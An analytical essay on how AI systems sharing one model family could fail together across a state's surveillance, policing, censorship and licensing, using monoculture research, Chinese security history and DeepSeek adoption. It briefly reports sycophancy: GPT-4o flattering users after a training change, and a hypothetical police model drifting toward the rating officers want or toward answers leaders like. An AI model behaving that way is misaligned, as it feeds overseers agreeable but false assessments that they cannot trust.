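# Correlated failure when one family of AI models runs a state's surveillance, policing, censorship and administration

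## What does it mean for a state's means of control to fail together?

An authoritarian state controls its population through four kinds of work. Surveillance records what people do, through cameras, phone data and informants. Policing decides whom to question, detain or arrest. Censorship removes speech and often the speaker's account. Administration issues permits, licences, benefits and travel papers, and can withhold them as a penalty. The bodies and systems that do this work make up the state's coercive apparatus. Any one of them can fail alone, but their failures are correlated if several fail together more often than they would if each failed independently.

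Artificial intelligence creates a new way for such a failure to happen. If all four functions run on versions of the same AI model, one defect, one bad software change or one server outage may affect all of them. No known state depends entirely on one family of models, and China's security technology remains fragmented, so total dependence is a hypothetical scenario for working out what could go wrong.

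### Four agencies and one model

Lin, an invented shopkeeper, lives in a provincial city under such a system. On Monday a street camera records her outside an office where people hand in complaints against officials, and a model describes the footage briefly and scores how much attention it deserves. The police keep a file on her, which their model condenses into a risk rating. She posts about a land dispute, and the censors' model determines whether the post stays up. On Friday she applies to renew her trading permit, and the licensing bureau's model recommends approval, refusal or a closer look. The surveillance, police, censorship and licensing offices have separate staff, budgets and chains of command, but they all use adapted versions of one model.

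This arrangement would be technically ordinary. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses "foundation model" to mean a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Training fixes the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An agency can adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the agency's own examples, or by leaving the weights alone and writing different instructions. Few organisations can afford to build a leading foundation model, which is why *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects many AI systems to run on a small number of similar models.

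A model family is a set of models from one developer that share training data, methods or weights. Large and small members typically share architectural components, training pipelines and instruction tuning, which *CritICL* (2026) offers as a plausible but unproven reason why they tend to fail in similar ways. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. A ministry with its own copy no longer needs the developer's servers, but the copy keeps any faults it had when it was downloaded. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), nobody can roll back all the copies of a published model or ensure that every copy gets a safety update.

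Researchers call reliance on the same model "monoculture", after the farming of a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used the word for many decision-makers who rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues widened it to include systems that only share components, such as training data. Lin's four offices fit the wider sense, as does much civilian AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes applications in healthcare, finance and education that rely on a small number of models, where a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it.

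### Outages, faulty updates and blind spots

The 2021 survey *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* compares a foundation model to a part used in many makes of car, since "a bias or failure of service" in it could spread to the systems built on it. Bias, loss of service and a bad software change are very different problems for a state.

An outage is a period when a system produces no usable output, for instance because a data centre has lost power. Staff in all four offices would notice quickly. An outage stops all four offices only if they share servers, a network or other infrastructure. Copies of the model running locally in each office would not stop together merely because they have the same weights.

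A faulty update is a change to software, model or instructions that makes a working system misbehave. The system keeps producing output, which may look normal. *AI in Government*, by the blogger prue (2025), applies two examples from public chatbots to government use. OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable after the company changed the signals it rewarded in training, partly by adding users' up and down votes. OpenAI admitted that it had no specific test for this fault before release. xAI's Grok began to insert remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on other subjects. prue does not settle on a cause for the Grok episode, but lists tampered instructions as one possibility. A police model with GPT-4o's fault would drift towards whatever rating the officer using it seemed to want.

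A blind spot is a kind of input that a model reliably misjudges. It can date from the original training, so it needs no triggering event, and it may stay hidden for years. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows how several models can acquire the same blind spot. Suppose the models are trained on the same *n* randomly drawn cases, and a group makes up a share *p* of all cases. The probability that the sample contains nobody from the group is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group of one in 10,000, that is about 37% with a sample of 10,000 and below 1% with a sample of 50,000. If the group is missing, every model trained on the sample lacks the evidence to tell its members apart from other unseen cases, and all of them may err on the same person while scoring well overall. Foundation models learn from far more data than this, so a group's complete absence is more likely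 to matter in an agency's own small set of labelled files.

The shared base model can also have blind spots, and Cohen and colleagues note that redoing only the fine-tuning generally cannot repair them. Suppose the base model misreads the dialect that Lin's neighbours use. That dialect appears in her post, the transcript of her police interview, the placard she holds up to the camera and the covering letter of her permit application. Four offices then misread her for the same reason, and each could retrain its model on its own files without discovering that reason.

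How the public experiences a breakdown depends on whether a control fails open or closed. An electric lock fails open if it releases when the power goes out, and fails closed if it stays shut. Each office in the example could fail either way.

| Function | If it fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Cameras record, but no alert about anyone reaches an officer | Every passer-by at the complaints office sets off an alert |
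| Policing | Officers wave through people who have no risk rating | Officers stop everyone who has no risk rating |
| Censorship | All posts appear | No post appears until a human has read it |
| Administration | Permits renew automatically | Renewals stop across the city |

A single outage can therefore make some offices' systems fail closed (block by default) and others fail open (allow by default), depending on what their engineers chose beforehand. A censor worried about protest has reason to choose failing closed, but if a licensing bureau does the same, shops may have to shut. Blind spots are narrower than outages. They produce false negatives (real cases missed) or false positives (innocent cases flagged) for one kind of person, while the control keeps working for everybody else.

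### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose each of the four agencies misses 5% of the cases it should catch. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss the same case is 0.05⁴, or 6.25 in a million. If instead all their misses come from one shared model, they all miss the same cases, and the chance is 5%, which is 8,000 times as high.

Each agency is as accurate in the second case as in the first, but the agencies now all miss the same people. When misses are independent, about 185,000 people in a million slip past at least one agency, but another agency catches almost all of them. When misses are shared, the number falls to 50,000, but no agency catches any of them. An official who checked each agency's error rate separately would not see this difference.

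The effect is large even when the agencies share only some of their failures. If one case in a hundred falls into a blind spot common to all four agencies, and the rest of each agency's 5% miss rate is independent, all four miss the same cases about 10,000 times in a million. That is still 1,600 times the figure for fully independent failures, although the common fault causes only a fifth of each agency's misses.

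*Picking on the Same Person* bases its measure on this ratio. Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the product of the systems' separate failure rates. If the systems failed independently, the result would be 1. A higher result means that they all fail the same people more often than chance would predict. For four systems that each fail 5% of people, the highest possible value is 8,000.

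Real agencies would not start from 1, however, because some cases are hard for any system. Two camera systems with nothing in common may both miss a masked face at night. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed two large collections of language models' test answers and found that the apparent excess agreement shrank substantially, and sometimes turned slightly negative, after allowing for some questions being harder than others. It also found that in a collection made up only of closely related models, mistakes that come from the common design look like the result of hard questions, so the statistics no longer show the monoculture. The distinction matters for a state because a differently built backup could catch the cases that are hard only for the shared model, but would do little about the masked face.

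Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components makes outcomes more alike, and got mixed results. They first tested shared data, using records that included German credit contracts and American census returns. They trained small groups of simple models, with each model in a group predicting something different, such as whether a person had a job or had health insurance. The models in a group trained either on the same records or on separate batches from the same pool. When they shared records, there were generally more people whom every model got wrong, although average error rates were nearly identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups.

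Their tests of shared foundation models gave less clear results. They trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from scratch and others by adapting CLIP, a foundation model for images. They expected the CLIP-based models to fail the same people most often, but the models trained from scratch did. They conjecture that the from-scratch models picked up the quirks of the celebrity photographs because they had seen nothing else, while CLIP's much broader training protected the other models from this. In both the image tests and a parallel set on text, training a small classifier on top of an unchanged foundation model gave more uniform failures than fine-tuning the whole model.

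If that last pattern carries over, four agencies that only write different instructions for one model are more exposed than four that retrain it heavily. The experiments did not test instructions, though, and they used models that are small by 2026 standards. A more recent result suggests that sharing a base makes errors more correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two models trained to grade answers, built from the same base by the same procedure but with different random starting points. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. This is only one pair, and Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reported that separately built commercial systems also fail together more often than chance predicts.

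### A worse result without any breakdown

Monoculture can do damage even when the shared algorithm works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available on its list. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters but gives both firms the same list. Under two conditions on how ranking errors behave, there is always some level of accuracy above the recruiters' at which each firm does best by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But at that level, the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had used their own recruiters.

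The reason is that a firm choosing second from the shared list must take the second name on it. An independent list of equal accuracy would add information and give that firm a better candidate on average. If the two lists agree on the best candidate, the firm takes the second name on its own list and loses nothing. If they disagree, its own favourite is still available and, by the first condition, is worth more on average than a second choice. Both firms adopt the shared algorithm anyway, because each counts only its own gain in accuracy. By the second condition, a more accurate first choice leaves a poorer pool for the other firm, and the firm choosing first does not bear that loss.

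The loss from sharing a ranking may be small. It is about 4% in one of the paper's examples with three candidates, and sharing makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors. Security agencies also do not compete for recruits in this way, and the nearest parallel is their limited attention. If the police can follow 100 people and the censors can then read the accounts of 100 more, a shared ranking gives the censors the people ranked 101 to 200. A separate ranking might lead them to someone the police model ranked 5,000th.

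Raghavan has since argued for a milder view. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) call the 2021 gap modest and point out that human recruiters share biases too. They add that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes which people go without work but not how many. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

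These reassurances apply poorly to a state's means of control. A censorship system leaves a post up if its score passes a fixed cut-off, however many other posts pass, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm does leave more people rejected everywhere when cut-offs are fixed in this way. The reassurances also rely on competition, since a firm profits by finding good candidates whom its rivals' algorithm overlooked. No such market rewards a police bureau for finding what the ministry's model missed.

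Their strongest point, that a single system can pool the judgments of many different algorithms, does apply to a state. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, such an ensemble did slightly better than separate algorithms and clearly better than one ordinary shared algorithm. They doubt that it is practical, because somebody must still pay to build all the parts. It would also be one system, so Lin's four offices would still lose it in the same outage.

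## How do human security bureaucracies fail, and are their failures really scattered?

Suppose people did all the work in Lin's four offices. The constable on her street may have heard about the land dispute from her neighbours, while the censor has seen only her post. The licensing clerk may dislike her cousin or be in a hurry to leave. Each can misjudge her, but usually for different reasons, so a mistake in one office doesn't make the same mistake much more likely in another. Security bureaucracies often fail in this scattered way, but they have also failed all at once, and such failures have contributed to a famine that killed millions and to the fall of governments.

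### Why an official's mistake often stays local

Pei (2024), in *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, used local yearbooks, police gazetteers and policing textbooks to study China's domestic spying, and found that it still depends mainly on people. Protesters can defeat cameras with masks and hoods, as some did in November 2022, and anyone can switch off a phone. Officers and informants fill the gaps this leaves.

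Special units within China's police do most of the political spying. Extrapolating from a few local records, Pei estimates that they have 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one full-time employee for every 165 people. Units as small as China's cannot watch many people themselves, so they supervise routine surveillance by ordinary police stations and recruit informants. In 2005, the unit in one district of the city of Daqing recruited 225 secret personnel and 573 people who passed on information.

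This arrangement divides knowledge among many people who see different things. In Miyi county in 2008, informants told the police that teachers at one school were trying to organise a strike online. If those informants had missed it, the police would not have known what was happening at one school.

China's other domestic secret service, the Ministry of State Security, mainly watches ethnic minorities and people with foreign contacts. Much of what its local bureaus learn stays within the province. In 1998 the bureau in Yichang sent 31 pieces of information to higher authorities. Provincial and city party committees used ten, the provincial State Security agency eight, the provincial government one and the ministry in Beijing one. A false report from Yichang would mostly have misled officials in the same province.

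Local interests and uneven effort scatter mistakes further. *The Power Vertical* (Schwarck, 2024) reports that until 2000, local party committees effectively controlled the State Security bureaus, and local budgets paid their officers' salaries. Funding differed widely between the coast and the interior, and officers complained of poor pay. Party committees blocked some operations, and some believed more security work would scare away foreign and Taiwanese businessmen. The committees also held back bad news that might discredit them, which delayed decisions higher up. Bureaus in different regions found it hard to work together.

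These habits did not make failures fully independent, since every city that courted Taiwanese investors had a similar reason not to scrutinize them. Failures are probably also less scattered now. Beijing put city bureaus under provincial ones in 2000 and, as far as the sparse evidence shows, put the whole system under the ministry in about 2016 or 2017. Local party leaders can now do less to hide bad news from the ministry, but every bureau has reason to follow the ministry if it picks the wrong target.

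The two secret services mostly divide the work, so they usually don't give the state a second chance to catch a suspect. When an activist under police watch returned from a trip to Taiwan in 2011, the provincial State Security bureau took over her case from the police. The party does call on both services at tense moments, such as the 2008 Beijing Olympics.

### Duplication as protection

A state can also duplicate work on purpose. The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for this in a 1969 article on redundancy in public administration. He began with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger, in which the pilot compensated for a rudder problem with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau argued that overlap between agencies protects a government in much the same way as spare controls protect an airliner. Many administrative reformers treated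 overlap as waste and wanted to give each task to exactly one agency.

Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a system with enough redundancy can be reliable even if its parts are not. Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, quotes an example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor. If any one of a car's three brake circuits can stop it, and each fails independently one time in ten, all three fail together only one time in 1,000. Landau concludes, in a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's blog post *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), that redundancy can be affordable because reliability grows much faster than the number of parts.

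Overlap also exposes mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes another passage in which Landau wrote that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. If one office wrongly rates Lin as a threat, nothing reveals the mistake unless a second office rates her separately and disagrees, which gives somebody a reason to check.

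Adding agencies doesn't protect against a blind spot they all share, just as adding brake circuits doesn't protect against a fault that disables them all. If a leak in a common fluid tank disables every circuit one time in a hundred, the chance of losing all the brakes is at least 1%, even with ten circuits. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's technical reports archive, gives the general rule that the chance of total failure never falls below the chance of the common cause, however many backups there are.

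Officials also react to one another, unlike brake circuits. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) faults earlier work for treating agencies' actions as fixed, although agencies can choose how hard to work and may have different goals from the ruler. Two agencies with the same task may compete over it. Each may also leave it to the other, so the overlap can cause the task to be neglected.

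### Why rulers divide their security services

Rulers often keep rival security services to guard against a coup rather than to catch errors. Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), describes the "coercive dilemma" of an autocrat who has to guard against both the population and his own security chiefs. To prevent a coup, he splits the services and recruits from a narrow social group, but to prevent popular unrest, he needs a unified service with informants throughout society. He cannot fully do both, and Greitens argues that he designs for whichever threat looks worse when he takes power. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had several internal and military services with no common coordinator, while East Germany concentrated the work in the Stasi.

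Fragmented security services gather less intelligence about the population, so they cannot pick out their targets as well. Greitens finds that they use more violence and use it less selectively. In the Weatherhead East Asian Institute's *WEAI Author Q&A*, she contrasts Taiwan, where state violence fell during the 1950s, with the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, where it rose steadily. A contribution to *A Roundtable Review of Dictators and their Secret Police* (Luo, Casey and others, 2017) cautions that repression also has causes beyond the organisation of the security services.

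Landau and Greitens seem to disagree about overlap because they have different arrangements in mind. Landau's agencies can catch each other's mistakes because somebody compares their results. In Greitens's case, the ruler has set the services against each other, which gives them reason to hide their results, so one service may have a fact that another is missing and nobody connects them. The ruler still benefits because a conspiracy in one service does not automatically include the others.

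China falls somewhere in between. In Kuo's interview *‘The Sentinel State’*, Pei describes surveillance that involves many agencies, state firms, universities and neighbourhood committees, with a party committee coordinating them at every level of the state. Such a committee can compare their reports, but it can also send the same mistaken instruction to all of them.

### The harvests of 1958

The best evidence that officials can fail together comes from the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to industrialise China quickly. In June, village officials in Henan province claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes per hectare. Others claimed more within days, and by late September officials in Qinghai claimed more than four times as much. The record claim for rice, from Guangdong, was about 450 tonnes per hectare, whereas Chinese rice farmers today harvest roughly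 seven.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), lists the grain output that 22 Chinese provinces reported for 1958. All 22 exaggerated, by between 13.4% in Jilin and 307.8% in Shandong. According to Alexander's *The Great Famine*, the Communist Party's Central Committee put national output at 375 million tonnes that December, about twice the 1957 figure.

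Officials across the provinces reported false figures without being told to, because they all had the same motive. Mao promoted enthusiasts, while cautious leaders such as Pan Fusheng, the head of Henan, lost their posts. Beijing had no other way to check the figures. The government had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. The press reported only miracles, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw.

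Beijing then acted on the reports. Mao and other leaders worried about having too much grain, and in 1958 he proposed planting less. The sown area fell from 128 million hectares that year to 116 million in 1959, as officials across the country carried out the same bad order. Net grain exports reached a record 4.16 million tonnes in 1959. The famine killed more than four million people that year and more than ten million in 1960. Nationwide relief began only in early 1961.

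Fan and colleagues infer from two flows of grain that local officials knew more about the famine than they reported. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to peasants in need. By 1959 at the latest, provincial officials were selling back more where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not take systematically less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Officials in the provinces therefore knew about the famine, but their reporting failed everywhere at once.

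How far the provinces deceived Beijing is open to dispute. Zhou Xun (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, draws on Chinese state archives and concludes that the Leap's failure was soon evident and was deliberately neglected. If the leadership was among those who ignored it, honest reports would have helped less than Fan and colleagues suppose. Both accounts still describe a common cause, since officials at every level depended on the approval of a leader who did not want bad news.

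### How a refusal to obey spreads

Rulers also have to fear the opposite failure, in which the security forces stop obeying. Greitens cites the Soviet Union in 1991 and Tunisia and Egypt in 2011 as cases where the security forces' willingness and ability to repress helped decide whether the regime survived.

The mutiny in Petrograd, then Russia's capital, shows how such a refusal can spread. On 11 March 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators. That night their sergeants agreed not to fire on them again. In the morning the soldiers refused to go out, killed their commander and went to neighbouring barracks to persuade other regiments to join them. Most of the garrison had mutinied within about two days, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated on 15 March.

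Each soldier had to guess what the others would do, because an army can shoot one mutineer but not a whole garrison. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model shows how much can depend on what others do. In a group of ten soldiers, suppose one will refuse to fire whatever happens, another will refuse once one person has refused, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who needs nine examples. All ten end up refusing. But if the soldier who needed one example needs two instead, the first man refuses alone and the other nine obey, although opinion in the group has hardly changed.

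Mutiny takes time to spread this way, which leaves room for bargaining. Commanders can isolate the first men to refuse orders, move units around or offer better pay. Mutineers can promise other units safety in numbers, and wavering officers can ask the opposition for an amnesty.

### How copies of one model differ

Four identical copies of a model, with the same settings and the same misleading input, can make the same error in the same second without exchanging a message or following another copy's example. Wikipedia's *Redundancy (engineering)* explains that identical software contains identical flaws. Lin's offices use adapted versions and see different documents, so their errors would overlap less completely.

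The comparison below is an inference from how organisations and software work.

| | Human officials | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the shared error | A common order, a common incentive or the example of others | Common training, instructions or updates |
| Speed of spread | Hours to months, as people hear news and make up their minds | No delay if every copy already has the flaw; otherwise as fast as the update goes out |
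| Visible warning signs | Grumbling, absence and slow obedience, though people can hide their views | Often none, because faulty output can look normal |
| Ability to improvise | An officer can notice that something is wrong and try another way | Copies tend to respond alike, so a poor response recurs in every office |
| Speed of repair | Slow, because the state must replace people or change their incentives | Fast for a known bad update, slow for a fault in the base model |

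The model's clearest advantage over human officials is that it is easier to repair. Engineers who know which update caused the trouble can restore the previous version in every office within hours, whereas Mao's government had no comparable way to reverse a change in how its provincial officials behaved.

A ruler can also test a model on a thousand invented riots, whereas he learns how his soldiers will act only when he gives the order. But engineers find only the faults they test for, as the release of the overly agreeable GPT-4o showed.

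People are better at improvising than AI models, sometimes even while taking part in a joint failure. The provincial officials who sold grain back to peasants were working around the consequences of a policy while they and their colleagues publicly praised it. Four copies of a model given the same bad instruction might all follow it exactly.

### Could automation remove the failure that rulers fear most?

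Pei points out in Kuo's interview that crushing open resistance may not save a dictatorship, because the security forces, and especially the military, may not carry out its orders. An AI model does not get tired or go on strike, and it has no relatives in the crowd. A regime that automated enough of the security forces' work might avoid a kind of joint failure that has ended other regimes, and occasional outages could be a minor problem by comparison.

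Timing strengthens this argument. Soldiers are most likely to defect when crowds fill the streets, which is when a ruler needs them most. Servers usually fail for reasons unrelated to politics, and a censorship outage on a quiet night may do the regime no harm. This advantage over soldiers shrinks if the crisis itself causes the failure, for instance because the model misclassifies a flood of unfamiliar posts, or because opponents found a blind spot earlier and waited for the crisis to exploit it.

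A model can rank files and delete posts, but a regime still relies on people to make arrests, guard prisons and face crowds. If they refuse, even a model that works perfectly can do little about it. A model may help more with what Pei calls preventive repression, which uses intelligence, surveillance and intimidation to stop resistance before it starts. If the regime prevents more protests this way, it has to test its soldiers' loyalty less often.

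A ruler who relied on a single model would still fear a coup. Greitens stresses that an agency strong enough to repress effectively can also threaten the ruler. With a single model, some of that power passes to the few engineers and officials who can change its instructions. The ruler could contain rival agencies by giving them separate models, but he would lose some of the pooled intelligence that made a single model attractive.

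Automation could make false reporting either rarer or more uniform. A model that analyzes camera footage directly might bypass a local official who hides bad news. But local police still write many of the files that such a model would be trained on, and its engineers decide which answers count as good. If the engineers reward answers that leaders like, every copy of the model will tend to give such answers. In 1958 the gap between Jilin's 13.4% and Shandong's 307.8% made the provinces' claims inconsistent, which could have led a suspicious reader in Beijing to doubt them. Copies with the same bias would produce consistent reports, which would look like confirmation.

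## How concentrated is the technology behind China's security agencies?

The example assumes that Lin's four offices share one model. Real Chinese agencies buy their technology separately, district by district, and much of it doesn't work well together. But a few large manufacturers supply many of their cameras, and since early 2025 police, prison, prosecution and city offices in different provinces have announced that they use the same family of language models, DeepSeek. Concentration therefore varies considerably between parts of the technology, and the public evidence rarely shows any supplier's share.

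### From a street camera to a police file

If a camera in a real Chinese city filmed Lin outside the complaints office, the footage would pass through several layers of technology, each with its own suppliers.

A surveillance camera in China may well be a Hikvision. *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), a *Financial Times* investigation, describes the company as the country's biggest video surveillance group. Fergus Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, also names Dahua and SenseTime as suppliers of camera networks in an interview with CIVICUS, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). Huawei makes camera systems for governments too, according to *China’s Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* in *The New York Times*. Newer cameras contain an "edge chip"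 that can analyse the picture inside the camera. One person with direct knowledge of the matter told Olcott that Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics supplied these chips to Hikvision.

An intermediary server collects footage from many cameras and passes it on to a data centre, which a cloud company sometimes owns. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for ASPI, found that Baidu's cloud hosts parts of the city-management network in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. China is also building a national network to pool computing capacity across public and private data centres, which RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes as part of a general industrial policy. The network's role in police work is unclear.

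A data platform then joins the footage to other records. Pudong's platform, known as the City Brain, tracks 150 indicators, including emergency calls and waste disposal violations. Western media reported in 2021 that it drew on at least 290,000 cameras. Townships have separate platforms below it, and communities and villages have smaller ones below those.

Two kinds of AI model interpret this material. Vision models recognise faces, vehicles and crowds, and Chinese agencies already used them widely before the boom in generative AI. Language models can summarise a file, answer an officer's question or draft a document. Well-known Chinese families of language models include DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark.

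Finally, local companies called integrators do much of the work of fitting the parts together, and different cities could easily choose different companies. Police in the city of Wuxi, for example, worked with eight local AI companies to build patrol robots and robotic dogs, according to *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*.

### Sixteen years of separate purchases

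ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) provides the fullest historical evidence on who bought which surveillance technology. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from central and local governments, dated between 2004 and mid-May 2020. They found that officials were buying surveillance technology in the most crowded cities and the smallest hamlets, that coordination was "partial at best", and that the results were uncertain.

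The published documents include a facial recognition plan for the township of Xiqiao, a camera plan for an urban district of Harbin and a feasibility study for a county in Xinjiang. Each place had its own scheme, so a flaw in Xiqiao's software would have had no obvious way to affect Harbin's system unless both had bought the same product.

These notices record what an office meant to buy, which may differ from what it installed or kept running, and they end before Chinese agencies had today's kind of language models. Nobody can use them to calculate shares of installed cameras, because no reliable total exists. Ryan and colleagues report that the authorities publish no comprehensive count and that outside estimates generally run to hundreds of millions. One estimate gives 600 million cameras for Skynet alone, one of many overlapping surveillance programmes.

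### Upgrading old networks since 2024

In 2024 the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, told police forces to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing, which uses data to anticipate crime or unrest. Olcott examined more than a dozen procurement documents and interviewed people familiar with the contracts to find out what local forces then bought.

The budgets in 12 tenders ranged from just under 1 million yuan to about 10 million yuan per district. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan province, set aside 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour, or roughly 5,100 yuan per camera. These sums are small compared with the 300 billion yuan that analysts think the authorities spent on the first generation of equipment in the mid-2010s. Olcott infers that districts are adding AI to their existing networks rather than rebuilding them,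 so neighbouring networks are likely to keep many of their old differences.

Over the past two years, Hikvision and Huawei have released equipment with built-in vision and language models. With Hikvision's latest products, an officer can find footage by typing "a woman wearing a red hat", whereas the earlier system needed a picture to search with. The new cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, so some authorities keep their old cameras and replace the intermediary servers with "AI PCs", which analyse video locally and reduce cloud computing bills. An AI PC may also keep working after it loses its link to the data centre, which makes a shared outage less likely but does not remove a model's blind spots.

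The upgrade may also increase dependence on the manufacturer. A district can buy cameras from one company and analysis software from another, but if it buys cameras with the software built in, it also gets whatever model the manufacturer chose. Olcott does not identify the language models in Hikvision's and Huawei's products. The two brands might use unrelated models or adapted versions of the same one, and whether the models are related matters more for correlated failure than which company made the camera.

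### Why contracts give no reliable market share

Olcott gives no market shares. They are hard to calculate partly because Hikvision's distributors, rather than Hikvision itself, bid for contracts such as a Datong police tender that included a long list of Hikvision equipment. If ten distributors each won one contract and all installed Hikvision cameras, a count of winning bidders would find ten suppliers with 10% each, although one manufacturer made everything. A better count would need the equipment lists from a large and representative set of tenders. Twelve tenders show what some forces are buying, but are far too few for a national estimate.

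Purchase records are even less useful for language models. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* points out that organisations can run the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM on their own hardware without paying for a licence. If a police bureau downloads DeepSeek, its accounts may show only the servers and the integrator's fee. A researcher who added up every contract in China could therefore miss the model that agencies share most widely.

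### One vendor, one platform or one model family

Agencies can depend on the same company without using the same model. iFlyTek began in 1999 as a voice-recognition company, and Ryan and colleagues report that its technology is now used in surveillance, policing, courts, prosecutors' offices and prisons. It developed Shanghai's 206 System, which has combined data from the police, prosecutors and courts since 2019. It also developed a case-handling system that Anhui province launched in April 2025. In Hefei, Anhui's capital, it helped a public agency build a language model that checks tenders for unfair conditions and collusion. That model has reviewed about 36,000 documents since the start of 2025, according to People's Daily's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province*.

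Because iFlyTek does so many kinds of work, a bad update or the company's collapse could disrupt many offices at once. But its voice recogniser, face matcher and Spark do different jobs, and one can misjudge a person whom the others judge correctly. Its reach within the courts was also limited. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies had deployed Spark, but only 28 of them were courts, less than 1% of the more than 3,000 in China.

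Agencies can also depend on a shared platform. In 2023 the town of Zhangjiang in Pudong commissioned a system, ultimately from Baidu, to analyse 2,300 video sources with visual algorithms. It was meant to find illegally parked vehicles and raise an alarm when crowds gathered, and it could pass alarms up to the City Brain. If the City Brain failed, those alarms would no longer reach the district's control centre, even if all of Zhangjiang's vision models still worked. The police might also lose access to some video, since Shanghai media reported in 2019 that the City Brain shared more than 8,000 video channels with them.

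Agencies can depend on the same model family without sharing a vendor or a platform. Two police forces can hire rival integrators, use separate servers and still run copies of DeepSeek with the same faults. Adapting the model may not remove those faults. *DeepSeek: A Tool Tuned for Social Governance* (Colville, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation article, reports that several retrained versions of DeepSeek still repeated a false line from Chinese state media about Taiwan's history.

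Offices that use different brands can also be running related models. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it included smaller versions made by training Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. An office with modest hardware that announces it has installed "DeepSeek" may therefore be running a modified Qwen model, and might share some blind spots with offices that use Qwen under its own name.

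Separately built families also have to follow the same political rules. A national standard issued in 2025 requires providers of generative AI services to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. The models must refuse at least 95% of the questions on forbidden subjects. Counting vendors, or even model families, would not reveal this common influence.

### How widely agencies use DeepSeek

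Local agencies began announcing that they had adopted DeepSeek soon after R1 appeared. The examples below, from Colville and from Ryan and colleagues, all date from February and March 2025.

| Work | Announced use of DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Policing | Chengdu's police connected it to their data centres. Police in Weiyuan county, Gansu, described a platform that analyses suspects' movements and vehicles. |
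| City management | Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to its City Brain to help process data. |
| Public complaints | Liaoning province added it to a help hotline to send complaints to the right department. |
| Prosecution | Shanghai's prosecutors added it to their AI work on a system that reviews evidence and recommends sentences. |
| Prisons | Fujian's prison administration said it was using it to build profiles of prisoners and plan how to manage them. |

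The table is better evidence of how many kinds of office use DeepSeek than of how much they need it. For example, a police station in Nanchang used it to look up the law during a family's housing dispute. If it had failed, the officers could have found the law elsewhere. A failure in Chengdu could matter more, but the announcement that police there had connected DeepSeek to their data centres doesn't specify what they use it for.

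There are also good reasons to doubt some of the claims. Beijing wanted local governments to adopt AI, and using a free, popular Chinese model was a quick way to comply. One county party secretary in Guangxi ordered officials to download it onto their devices. Colville thinks some of the adoption may be more symbolic than substantive, and Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and sellers both have a motive to exaggerate. In September 2024, China's internet regulator advised government departments and people working in public safety not to rely only on AI for decisions. Announcements from early 2025 also don't show which offices have since changed models, or which version each one runs.

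There is much less evidence that police use Qwen. In the interview with CIVICUS, Ryan names Qwen and Ernie as models that censor or reshape descriptions of politically sensitive images, but this is evidence about the models' output to users, not about police use. Pudong had not announced any use of language models in its City Brain when Ryan and colleagues wrote, although Baidu, one of its main suppliers, sells them.

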